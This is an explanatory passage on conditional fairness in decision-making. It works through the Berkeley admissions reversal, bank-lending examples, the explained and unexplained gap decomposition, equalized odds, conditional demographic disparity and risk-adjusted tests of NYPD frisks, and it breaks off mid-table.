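# Conditional fairness: judging decisions by sensitive features once relevant features are held fixed

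## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Conditional fairness is a standard for judging decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a university place. It allows decisions to differ between people who differ in a relevant respect, such as income, but not by race, sex or another sensitive characteristic among people who are alike in that respect. Researchers now apply the standard mostly to machine-learning systems, but the problem is older. Its best-known illustration comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973.

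### The Berkeley admissions figures

Berkeley considered 12,763 applicants to 101 departments and interdepartmental majors that autumn. It admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women, so it appeared to favour men. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022) that such a gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the underlying admission rates were equal.

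In a 1975 paper in *Science*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell compared the records of men and women within each department, because each department chose its own students. The gap in favour of men disappeared, leaving a "small but statistically significant bias in favor of women" (quoted in Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017, *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*).

Two departments are enough to show how both findings can be true of the same applicants. The counts below come from *Berkeley Admissions Data*, which identifies departments only by letter.

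| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| Department F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| A and F together | 534 of 1,198 (45%) | 113 of 449 (25%) |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in Department A and a slightly higher one in Department F, yet a far lower one in the two combined. This is because 69% of the men in the table applied to Department A, which admitted nearly two thirds of its applicants, while 76% of the women applied to Department F, which admitted about one in sixteen. A group's combined rate is an average of its rates in the two departments, weighted by how many of its members applied to each, so the men's combined rate is closer to their rate in Department A and the women's is closer to their rate in Department F.

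The same thing happens, less starkly, across the six largest departments. According to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, these departments admitted 44.5% of their male applicants and 30.4% of their female applicants, although four of the six admitted women at a higher rate. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, removed the effect of the different weights by giving each department the same weight for both sexes, in proportion to its total number of applicants. The weighted averages were 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of the difference comes from Department A, though. In the other five departments, the differences run in both directions and roughly cancel, so the averages are weak evidence of a general preference for women.

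Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule had described similar effects around 1900. The reversal surprises people, but the arithmetic is sound. It also occurs outside admissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of people with known infections died in Italy than in China overall, but the share was larger in China within every age group.

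### Notation

Five letters are enough to describe Berkeley and every later case in the same terms.

- **S** is the sensitive feature, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which decisions should not rest. At Berkeley it is the applicant's sex.
- **L** stands for the relevant features, the ones people accept as good reasons for a difference in decisions. In the 1975 analysis L is the department.
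- **W** stands for the other features on file, which at a university might include a home address or the wording of a personal statement.
- **D** is the decision, here admission or rejection. It can also be a prediction that somebody uses in deciding, such as a credit score.
- **Y** is the true outcome that the decision-maker would like to know in advance, for example whether the applicant would finish the degree. Nobody knows Y at the time of the decision, and for rejected applicants nobody ever learns it.

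S can cover more than one characteristic. Barocas and colleagues point out that one can always merge several, such as race and sex, into a single S with a value for each combination, although this formal step does not describe the particular disadvantages that people in several such groups may suffer.

Whether a feature belongs in L or W is a matter of judgement, and people disagree about department choice. L is also limited to features in the available data, and the Berkeley figures contain no measure of how well qualified each applicant was. Barocas and colleagues suggest that the women who applied to engineering in 1973 may have been better qualified than the men who did. If so, equal admission rates within the department might have been a sign of discrimination.

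With the letters in place, the weighted average behind the reversal takes one line. Write P(D = 1 | S = s) for the share admitted among applicants of sex s, reading the upright bar as "among those with". Then

P(D = 1 | S = s) = Σ P(D = 1 | S = s, L = l) × P(L = l | S = s),

where the sum runs over all departments l. The first factor is the admission rate for that sex in one department. The second is the share of that sex who applied there. At Berkeley the first factor was, in most of the large departments, similar for men and women, and the second was very different. If men and women had spread their applications over the departments in the same proportions, the second factor would have been the same for both, and a lead for women in every department would have had to show up as a lead for women overall.

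### Independence, with and without a condition

Much of the debate about fair decisions uses terms from statistical independence. Two quantities are independent when knowing one does not help in guessing the other. If 30% of left-handed people and 30% of right-handed people wear glasses, then handedness and glasses are independent, because learning that a person is left-handed leaves the estimate at 30%. "U and V are independent" is usually written U ⊥ V.

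Two quantities U and V can also be independent *given* a third, Z, written U ⊥ V | Z. This means they are independent within every group of people who share the same value of Z, whether or not they are independent when the groups are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of going to bed in one's clothes and waking up with a headache, which tend to occur together because drinking leads to both. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers.

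| | Slept in their clothes | Undressed first |
|---|---|---|
| Drank heavily | 32 of 40 had a headache (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Drank little | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Everyone | 33 of 50 (66%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |

In the bottom row, where drink is not held fixed, clothes and headaches are dependent (66% against 17%). In each of the upper rows, clothes make no difference among people who drank the same amount, so headaches and clothes are independent given drink.

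Conditional independence neither implies plain independence nor follows from it. The table shows independence within groups without independence overall, and the opposite can also happen. Suppose a college has two departments, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. One admits 60 men and 40 women, and the other admits 40 men and 60 women. Overall the college admits half of each sex, so sex and admission are independent, yet they are dependent within each department. Ritov and colleagues regard such exact cancelling as rare in practice, but it means that equal overall admission rates do not establish equal treatment within departments, just as unequal overall rates at Berkeley did not establish unequal treatment there.

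### Blindness and demographic parity

Two simple ideas of fair decision-making come to most people's minds first, and they pull in opposite directions.

Blindness, also known as fairness through unawareness, means that the decision rule does not take S as an input. The rule depends only on L and W, so two people whose files differ only in S always get the same decision. This has an obvious appeal, and one can check it without statistics by reading the list of inputs.

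Car insurance shows the weakness of blindness. Ritov and colleagues recount that for decades US insurers charged drivers in mainly minority neighbourhoods more than drivers in mainly white ones. The insurers cited a higher risk of accidents in the minority neighbourhoods. Consumer advocates suspected them of evading the laws against pricing by race, because in a segregated city a driver's zip code (the US postal code) is a good predictor of the driver's race. A price set by zip code satisfies blindness whether it is an honest estimate of accident risk or a deliberate evasion of the law, so the criterion cannot settle the dispute.

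Statistical models make the problem worse. A predictive model is a formula with adjustable weights, which a fitting procedure sets so that the output matches Y as closely as possible in past cases. Correlated inputs carry overlapping information, so weight can move from one to another with little loss of accuracy. If the designer deletes S, its weight can shift to the inputs correlated with it. Barocas and colleagues observe that with enough of these inputs, the new model may give essentially the same outputs as the old one.

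Blindness can also be too strict. Barocas and colleagues mention that the right prescription sometimes depends on race because race correlates with an underlying medical cause. A doctor who had to ignore race and had no better measure of that cause could harm the patient.

Demographic parity ignores the inputs and looks at the results. It requires D to be independent of S with nothing held fixed:

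P(D = 1 | S = a) = P(D = 1 | S = b) for any two groups a and b.

This criterion requires every group to receive each decision at the same rate. It makes the zip-code prices suspect if minority drivers pay more overall, regardless of the inputs used to set them.

In some settings, it seems right to require equal chances across groups. Ritov and colleagues give the example of places at public secondary schools, which authorities often allocate by lottery. All families in a neighbourhood have the same claim to a place whatever their background, so nothing about an applicant counts as a reason for a better chance.

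They use the enforcement of cannabis law as an example of demographic parity going wrong. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, reported that an African American adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as an Anglo American adult to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. That comparison does not account for the rate of cannabis use in each group. If use was illegal and the groups used cannabis at different rates, a police force that charged every user and nobody else would violate demographic parity, but Ritov and colleagues argue that this would hardly make it discriminatory. The ratio of 2.8 therefore does not by itself settle whether enforcement was discriminatory. However, the argument provides no evidence that use did differ, and if both groups used cannabis equally, the whole disparity would still need explaining.

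Berkeley would also fail demographic parity. If the applicants to Departments A and F and the decisions about the men had stayed the same, admitting men and women at equal rates overall would have required very unequal rates within a department. Even if Department A had admitted all 108 of its female applicants, the two departments together would have admitted only 29% of the women, compared with 45% of the men. To close the remaining gap, Department F would have had to admit about 27% of its female applicants while admitting 6% of its male applicants.

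An institution can also meet demographic parity in bad faith. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen recruits then perform worse, so the company's hiring gives their group a poor track record.

### Relevant differences, and nothing beyond them

Blindness is too permissive because it accepts any difference that arises without the direct use of S, while demographic parity is too strict because it accepts no difference between groups, even one with a good reason. Most people's intuition about Berkeley falls between the two. Relevant differences may affect decisions, but S may not have any further effect. If women applied to departments that rejected most applicants, a lower overall admission rate for women may be acceptable, but a lower rate for women than for men in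 the same department would need some other justification. Conditional parity formalizes this intuition by requiring demographic parity separately within each group of people who have the same values of L.

Conditional fairness draws on the old principle that like cases should be treated alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* says that all accounts that judge fairness by comparing people share this principle but disagree about which kinds of likeness matter. For example, critics and defenders of COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a person will reoffend, could both claim to be treating like cases alike. COMPAS does not base its predictions on race, but in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Critics compared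 people who did not go on to reoffend, and found that the Black people among them were much more likely to have received a high-risk score. Defenders compared people with the same score, and found that Black and white defendants were equally likely to reoffend.

A complaint of discrimination always contains a claim, stated or not, about which people are comparable. Ritov and colleagues give the example of a woman at a consulting firm who says that the firm treats her worse than the men in her position. By comparing herself with those men, she accepts that the firm may pay senior staff more than junior staff. A colleague who believed the firm was slow to promote women would not accept that, and would compare herself with different men.

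## The criterion defined, with a worked example

Before anyone can apply conditional parity, someone has to choose the relevant features L, and that choice fixes who counts as comparable with whom. The criterion then requires S to make no difference among comparable people:

P(D | S, L) = P(D | L).

The left-hand side is the chance of a decision for members of one group who have certain relevant features. The right-hand side is the chance for everybody with those features, whatever their group. If income is the only relevant feature and a bank approves 80% of all high earners, it has to approve 80% of the high earners in each group. In the notation for conditional independence, the criterion is D ⊥ S | L.

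Independence is symmetric, so the condition is equivalent to P(S | D, L) = P(S | L). In this form, it requires each group to make up the same share of approved high earners as of rejected high earners. The two forms can lead to different ways of measuring a violation.

The comparison requires members of both groups with the same value of L. If everyone in one group earned more than everyone in the other, no two applicants from different groups would have the same income, and the bank could approve or reject anyone without violating the equation.

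Real decisions rarely match exactly, so Ritov and colleagues also define an approximate version with a tolerance ε. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest form of it is

|P(D = 1 | S = a, L = l) − P(D = 1 | S = b, L = l)| ≤ ε

for any two groups a and b and every value l. With ε = 0.05, the approval rates of comparable people may differ by up to five percentage points. This version judges a system by its worst value of L. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness*, take an average instead. Their measure, ΔCF, is the absolute gap between two groups at each value of L, weighted by how many people have that value. An average can hide a large gap that affects few people, while the worst gap in a small sample may be an accident of a handful of cases.

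D can also be a score. Ritov and colleagues point out that if D satisfies conditional parity, so does anything computed from D alone. If a credit score satisfies the criterion, a bank can therefore approve everyone above any cut-off, and the approvals will satisfy it too. Approvals that satisfy the criterion at one cut-off don't guarantee that the score does, because equal shares of two groups may clear that cut-off while unequal shares clear another. The approvals also may not satisfy the criterion if a loan officer considers something besides the score.

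### From "explainable discrimination" to a standard criterion

The comparison behind the equation is at least as old as the 1975 Berkeley analysis. It entered computer science through work on classifiers, models that sort people into classes such as "accept" and "reject". The existing methods for removing discrimination from classifiers enforced demographic parity, and Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, objected that this overshoots. In a widely used dataset of incomes, women worked 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4. A model that assigned both sexes the same average pay would give men less than women for the same hours, which the paper calls reverse discrimination. Its proposal was to remove only the part of a difference that an "explanatory" feature does not account for. (In that dataset the men also earned nearly three times as much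 as the women, $30,400 against $10,900, and a working week one sixth longer can hardly explain all of that.)

The same three researchers followed this with a longer paper, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013), which uses education as its example. If many of the men applying for a job are highly educated and few of the women are, an employer who selects on education will hire more men. The researchers regard that difference as neither undesirable nor illegal.

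The equation in its present form appeared in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), under the name conditional statistical parity. The paper applied it to the detention of defendants before trial, where judges would have to detain equal proportions of Black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions, for example. Ritov and colleagues gave the general definition in the same year, for any kind of D, and showed that several other fairness criteria are instances of it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists conditional statistical parity among the standard criteria for comparing groups.

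The terminology varies between papers. Xu and colleagues call the criterion conditional fairness, and the course notes *Group Fairness Metrics* call it conditional demographic parity. The features in L are "explanatory" in the 2011 paper, "legitimate" for Corbett-Davies and colleagues and "fair" for Xu and colleagues. Ritov and colleagues call them "discriminatory" because a firm is allowed to discriminate on them, but a reader used to other papers could easily take the word to mean S. The mathematics cannot determine which features belong in L. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that choice to the law or to experts in the field, and *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) likewise notes that the equation cannot justify its own conditions.

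### A bank with two groups of applicants

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Group A has 600 applicants with high incomes and 400 with low incomes, and group B has 300 and 700. In each income band, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of the city, and the rest live in the south.

The bank's rule is blind because it uses only income and postcode. The bank approves 90% of high earners in the north and 70% of those in the south. For low earners, the figures are 50% and 30%. Within each of these four categories, the bank chooses at random who gets a loan.

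| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| High income, north | 432 of 480 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| High income, south | 84 of 120 (70%) | 168 of 240 (70%) |
| All high earners | 516 of 600 (86%) | 222 of 300 (74%) |
| Low income, north | 160 of 320 (50%) | 70 of 140 (50%) |
| Low income, south | 24 of 80 (30%) | 168 of 560 (30%) |
| All low earners | 184 of 400 (46%) | 238 of 700 (34%) |
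| Everyone | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |

The bank approves 70% of group A and 46% of group B, so it fails demographic parity by 24 points. This gap exists partly because group A has more high earners. If the bank may take income into account, the fair comparison is within each income band, where the gap shrinks to 12 points (86% against 74% for high earners, and 46% against 34% for the others). The bank therefore also fails conditional parity when L is income.

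The remaining 12 points come from the postcode. Among high earners in both groups, the approval rate is 90% in the north and 70% elsewhere. Four fifths of group A's high earners live in the north, so their overall approval rate is 86%. Only one fifth of group B's do, so theirs is 74%. The same happens among low earners.

If we add postcode to L, we compare the two groups within each of the four combinations of income and postcode. Their approval rates are identical in each one, so the bank now passes, even though the rule, the applicants and the loans are the same as before.

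### Explained and unexplained gaps

Žliobaitė and colleagues supplied a formula for dividing such a gap into two parts. It starts from a benchmark r(l), the approval rate that everyone with relevant features l would have had under equal treatment. If both groups had faced the benchmark rates, any difference left between them would come from their different relevant features. That difference is the explained gap:

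explained gap = Σ [P(L = l | S = A) − P(L = l | S = B)] × r(l).

The unexplained gap is the rest of the total. For the benchmark, the paper takes the plain average of the two groups' actual rates at each value of L. When L is income, the bank's benchmark is therefore 80% for high earners (halfway between 86% and 74%) and 40% for low earners (halfway between 46% and 34%). High earners make up 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so

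explained gap = (0.6 − 0.3) × 0.80 + (0.4 − 0.7) × 0.40 = 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12.

Of the 24 points, 12 follow from the difference in incomes and 12 remain unexplained. If L also includes postcode, the same calculation over the four categories counts all 24 points as explained.

A little algebra turns the unexplained part into a more revealing form:

unexplained gap = Σ ½ [P(L = l | S = A) + P(L = l | S = B)] × (A's approval rate at l − B's approval rate at l).

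The unexplained gap is the average of the gaps inside the bands, with each band weighted by how common it is in the two groups. The bank has a gap of 12 points in both bands, so its unexplained gap is also 12 points. Gaps in opposite directions cancel, so the unexplained gap is zero at the college described earlier, where one department admits 60% of men and 40% of women and the other does the reverse. ΔCF ignores the direction of each gap, so it is 20 points for the college. Conditional parity therefore guarantees an unexplained gap of zero, but the converse does not hold.

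The 2011 paper justifies its choice of benchmark with a simple model of prejudice. A decision-maker scores each applicant on merit, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and accepts everyone above a threshold. If the men and women applying to a programme are equally capable, roughly as many men get in because of the bonus as women miss out because of the penalty, so the fair acceptance rate is about halfway between the men's and women's actual rates. If the decision-maker instead scored men correctly and only marked women down, the model would not apply, and the right benchmark would be the men's rate.

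The choice of benchmark can change how much of the gap income explains. Suppose a second bank has the same applicants and approves 90% of high earners in group A, 60% of high earners in group B, and 40% of low earners in both. Its overall approval rates are again 70% and 46%. Income explains 15 of the 24 points with group A's rates as the benchmark, 6 with group B's, and 10.5 with the average. At the first bank all three benchmarks give 12, but only because the gap between the groups is the same in both income bands. The unexplained part also doesn't always measure prejudice. The first bank never looked at anyone's group, and its 12 unexplained points come entirely from its use of postcodes.

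Žliobaitė and colleagues reject the alternative of using each band's actual approval rate with both groups pooled, and they show why with an invented university. Of its 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants, 800 women and 200 men apply to medicine, which admits 15% of the women and 25% of the men. The other 200 women and 800 men apply to computer science, which admits 35% of the women and 45% of the men. Averaging the male and female rates gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, but pooling the applicants gives 17% and 43%. Because most applicants to medicine are women, the bias against women makes medicine look more selective than it should be.

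Suppose the university replaces its staff with a model that admits 17% of applicants to medicine and 43% of applicants to computer science. Men and women have equal chances within each programme, so the model satisfies conditional parity given programme. Yet it admits 37.8% of men and 22.2% of women, a gap of 15.6 points, whereas the averaged rates would have left a gap of 12. Part of the old bias against women survives as a bias against medicine, the programme most women choose. For this reason, the 2011 paper requires each programme to admit men and women at the same rate, and requires that rate to be the benchmark. The later definitions keep only the first requirement, so a system can satisfy conditional parity even if the standards it sets for each band put one group at a disadvantage.

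### Nothing held fixed

If L is empty, everyone is comparable with everyone else and the equation reduces to P(D | S) = P(D), which is demographic parity. Adding features to L can make the criterion easier or harder to meet. The bank's gap falls from 24 points to 12 and then to zero as features are added. The college admits half of each sex, so it passes with L empty but fails once L includes the department.

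At the bank, too, conditional parity and demographic parity can each hold without the other. If the bank approved 80% of high earners and 40% of low earners in both groups, it would satisfy conditional parity given income. Its overall approval rates would be 64% for group A and 52% for group B, because group A has more high earners. Suppose instead that it kept those rates for group A but approved 85% of high earners and 55% of low earners in group B. Both groups would then have an overall rate of 64%, which satisfies demographic parity. But applicants in group B would be more likely to be approved than those in group A with the same income level.

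The bank can meet both criteria only by approving high and low earners at the same rate, which it presumably doesn't want to do. Under conditional parity, the overall gap between the groups' approval rates equals the difference in their shares of high earners (30 points here) multiplied by the difference between the approval rates for high and low earners, so the gap is zero only if the second difference is zero.

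Conditional parity can widen the overall gap between groups. If the bank with equal overall rates of 64% gave group B the same rates as group A in each band, the overall gap would grow from zero to 12 points.

### Holding the outcome fixed

Setting L equal to Y gives the criterion D ⊥ S | Y, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016 as equalized odds. For loans, Y records whether the applicant would repay. The bank must then approve the same share of each group among applicants who would repay, and the same share of each group among those who would not.

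Suppose a bank approves 85% of the people who would repay and 25% of the people who would default, in both group A and group B. Its decisions satisfy equalized odds because these rates are the same in both groups. If 75% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, the bank approves 70% of group A and 55% of group B, so its decisions fail demographic parity. A bank that could foresee every outcome and lent only to people who would repay would also satisfy equalized odds, however much the groups' repayment rates differed, because it would treat everyone with the same Y identically.

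Two weaker versions apply the criterion to only one outcome. Equal opportunity, from the same 2016 work, covers only people with the favourable outcome, here those who would repay. Predictive equality, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues call it, requires equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime if released. The critics of COMPAS, the reoffending score, relied on a comparison of this kind, while its defenders held the score fixed instead of the outcome. The defenders' standard amounts to Y ⊥ S | D, known as calibration. Ritov and colleagues' definition allows any quantity in place of D, so it covers calibration too.

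Equalized odds has the same form as conditional parity given income, but it conditions on the true outcome, Y, instead. A bank can read income from the application form, but it learns Y only after lending, and never for applicants it rejects. Equalized odds also allows approval rates to differ between groups only because of differences in Y. A bank that used income to predict repayment could treat high earners from both groups alike and still violate equalized odds if it made more mistakes about one group than the other.

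### Holding every input fixed

The opposite extreme is to put into L everything that the decision rule uses. A blind rule then satisfies conditional parity automatically. To see why, write the rule as f(L, W), the probability of approval for someone with relevant features L and other features W. Within one group, the approval rate at a given value of L is

P(D = 1 | S = s, L = l) = Σ f(l, w) × P(W = w | S = s, L = l),

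where the sum runs over the values w of the other features. Blindness guarantees that the first factor is the same for every group. It guarantees nothing about the second, which describes how the other features are distributed among people with the same L. At the bank, with income in L and postcode in W, the second factor puts 80% of group A's high earners in the north and only 20% of group B's. The whole 12-point gap comes from there.

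The gap would vanish if postcode had no effect on the decision, or if people with equal incomes were equally likely to live in the north whichever group they belonged to. It would also vanish if postcode moved from W into L, because W would then be empty, leaving only f(l). Ritov and colleagues warn that the criterion is then vacuous if L includes a proxy for S. An insurer who sets prices by zip code alone will pass any test that holds zip codes fixed, even if it chose the zip codes to pick out minority drivers. The table can't settle whether the bank may count postcode as relevant, because that is a question about lending and the city's history.

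Conditional parity does not imply blindness either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues looked for the rule satisfying conditional parity that best balances the crimes detention prevents against its costs. In general, that rule meets the criterion by using race (S) as an input: it detains people whose risk exceeds a cut-off that depends on both race and the legitimate factors.

### Conditional demographic disparity

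An equation that either holds or fails is of limited use to a court, which has to decide whether a difference is large enough to matter. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, therefore proposed a measure, conditional demographic disparity, as standard statistical evidence in European discrimination cases about automated systems. It compares the make-up of the people who lost out with the make-up of the people who benefited. At a given value of L, there is a disparity to group B's disadvantage if

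P(S = B | D = 0, L = l) > P(S = B | D = 1, L = l),

meaning that group B makes up a larger share of the rejected than of the approved. Among the bank's high earners, group B accounts for 78 of the 162 rejections (48%) and 222 of the 738 approvals (30%). Among low earners it accounts for 68% of the rejections and 56% of the approvals.

When the two shares are equal, conditional parity holds at that value of L. Wachter and colleagues prove this in an appendix. Let b₁ and b₀ be the numbers of approved and rejected applicants from group B, and a₁ and a₀ the same numbers for group A. Equal shares mean b₁/(b₁ + a₁) = b₀/(b₀ + a₀). Equal approval rates mean b₁/(b₁ + b₀) = a₁/(a₁ + a₀). Multiplying out the fractions turns both equations into b₁a₀ = b₀a₁.

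The measure therefore shows parity in the same cases as the criterion, but when parity fails, it also gives the size of the difference. Wachter and colleagues use "parity" for the pass-or-fail test, which they credit to Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, and "disparity" for a figure that shows a judge how large the difference is. They preferred a figure for two reasons. First, a company that makes millions of decisions will show statistically significant differences that are too small to affect anyone's life. Second, a search through every possible subgroup would find some violations by chance, even in an unbiased system. They recommend averaging over the values of L, weighted by the number of people at each value, unless there was already good reason to suspect a particular subgroup.

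In Berkeley's six largest departments, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones. Averaged over departments, the shares are 40% and 42%, a slight difference in women's favour. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a single-number measure, the average of the subgroups' disparities weighted by size. If each disparity is women's share of rejected applicants minus their share of admitted ones, Berkeley's number is −2 percentage points.

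The table gives the bank's results under four choices of L, in percentage points. In this example, the gap in approval rates happens to be the same at every value of L.

| Features in L | Gap in approval rates at each value of L | Explained gap | Unexplained gap | Conditional demographic disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24.6 |
| Income | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14.6 |
| Postcode | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8.6 |
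| Income and postcode | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, comparable people face the same 12-point gap, but the disparity is 14.6 points in one and 8.6 in the other. The reason is that a difference in shares also depends on the sizes of the groups. If group B makes up a fraction p of the people at some value of L, and the bank approves a fraction q of all the people there, then

difference in shares = gap in approval rates × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)].

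For a small minority, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and so is the disparity. Suppose that group A has 9,900 applicants and group B has 100, and that the bank again approves 70% of group A and 46% of group B. Group B then makes up 1.8% of the rejections and 0.7% of the approvals. The disparity is about 1.1 percentage points, although the approval rates differ by 24 points. A judge who saw only the disparity could think it trivial. Wachter and colleagues report both shares, so a judge can at least see that group B is more than twice as common among the rejected as among the approved.

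## Which features count as relevant

Whether the bank in the example may count postcode as relevant, and not only income, depends on the moral case for the criterion. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who are alike in every relevant respect deserve the same treatment.
2. The sensitive feature S is not itself a relevant respect.
3. L contains all the relevant respects and nothing else.
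4. Therefore the decision D should not vary with S among people who have the same L.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Most disputes are about what belongs in L, but the other two premises also have difficulties.

### Like treatment for like people

If two equally good applicants compete for the last place at a university, one must lose. A lottery still treats them alike because it gives them the same chance. Conditional parity therefore compares chances rather than individual results.

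The principle of treating like people alike requires more than conditional parity does. Suppose income is the only relevant feature, and a bank prefers northerners to southerners with the same income. Suppose also that the two groups defined by the sensitive feature are each spread evenly across north and south. The bank treats like people differently, but its preference disadvantages both groups equally, so conditional parity holds. Treating like people differently violates conditional parity only when it disadvantages one group more than the other.

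*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) discusses the objection that present similarities between people are a poor guide to fairness if injustice has shaped their abilities. For example, two applicants may have the same exam results although one of them studied at a much worse school. A defender of the principle can answer that the obstacles a person has overcome are then relevant too. This answer preserves the principle, but the dispute becomes one about which features belong in L.

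### When the sensitive feature carries information

Sometimes a sensitive feature helps to predict the outcome. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, mention that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. A risk score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk of reoffending. A judge who treats everyone with the same score alike will detain some women who are less likely to reoffend than the men with that score.

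One reply is that low risk is the reason for releasing somebody, and sex is only evidence of low risk. If L is the actual risk, women and men with the same L can get the same treatment, and S is still not relevant. But the judge now needs S to estimate L. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and many people object to it when an employer turns away young women because women, on average, take more parental leave. Anyone who accepts the judge's reasoning but rejects the employer's needs a further reason to distinguish them.

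Other people think S can matter for reasons unrelated to prediction. Some US universities considered race to promote diversity, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that they could not explicitly take it into account (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*). The safest version of the premise is a presumption that S is irrelevant unless someone gives a strong reason to think otherwise.

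### Leaving out too much, or putting in too much

Researchers who look for discrimination usually use regression, which estimates from past decisions how decisions vary with each feature while the others stay fixed. They often interpret any remaining difference between groups as discrimination, so the features they adjust for are the ones they accept as good reasons for a decision. Kaufman says in *Jay S. Kaufman on The Race Variable* that to adjust for a factor is to "excuse" it.

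If L is too narrow, the regression counts differences that have a good explanation as unfair. Suppose loan officers look at each applicant's payment history, which correlates with race, but the researcher's data do not include it. The regression may then show a racial gap among seemingly similar applicants even if the officers paid no attention to race. Jung and colleagues consider this problem, called omitted-variable bias, typical, because researchers can seldom measure everything that bears on a decision.

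If L (the set held fixed) includes too many features, the regression hides unjustified differences. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this included-variable bias. In an extreme case, adjusting for voice pitch in a study of sex discrimination would remove most of the measured effect of sex, because pitch is strongly correlated with sex.

Ayres used the Duke Power Company to illustrate the problem. From 1955, the company required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule shut out most of its Black employees, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court found that it had little to do with job performance. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would compare Black and white employees with the same schooling and show little racial disparity, because the adjustment would treat the disputed requirement as legitimate.

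Jung and colleagues give a simple model of the case. Half of the employees are Black, half of all employees have a diploma, and experience runs from 0 to 1 with the same spread in both groups. An employee with a diploma has a chance of promotion equal to their experience, and an employee without one has no chance. Suppose that 30% of the Black employees and 70% of the white employees have diplomas. Race makes no difference among employees with the same experience and schooling, because the company applies its rule evenly. But if only experience is in L, a Black employee halfway up the experience scale has a 15% chance of promotion (0.3 × 0.5) and a white employee has a 35% chance. Averaged over all levels of experience, the rule produces a gap of 20 points.

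The Court's finding makes the choice of L easy in this model, but real features are seldom so clear-cut. A zip code can stand in for race and also carry legitimate information about a loan, and Jung and colleagues concede that even a diploma probably predicts job performance a little. It would be wrong to include such a feature and also wrong to exclude it. Ayres proposed including doubtful features but capping the weight the regression can give them, though nobody has a good way to decide where to set the cap.

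### Comparing people of equal risk

Jung and colleagues avoid the choice by replacing the list of features with a single number. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, suits decisions with a clear and measurable purpose. They applied it to the New York Police Department's frisks, in which officers pat down a pedestrian's outer clothing. Officers may do this only if they believe the person is armed, so Y is whether a frisk would find a weapon.

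The first step is to estimate everyone's risk from all the recorded information:

R = P(Y = 1 | S, W),

where W covers every feature on file other than race, because nobody has yet singled out any of them as relevant. The next step is to check conditional parity with R as the only relevant feature, D ⊥ S | R. The regression for this is

log [P(D = 1 | S, R) / P(D = 0 | S, R)] = θ(S) + g(R).

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a frisk, where the odds are the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk. The function g describes how officers respond to risk, and θ(S) is the amount race adds to the log odds among people of equal risk, with white pedestrians set at zero. A feature can now justify a difference in frisk rates only to the extent that it helps predict weapons. This in effect keeps Ayres's cap but estimates it from the data.

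The data covered 2.2 million stops between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The researchers estimated risk from the frisks of 2008 and 2009, then compared officers' decisions in 2010 and 2011. The table gives the odds of a frisk relative to white pedestrians.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
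|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Nearly every recorded feature | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | about 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

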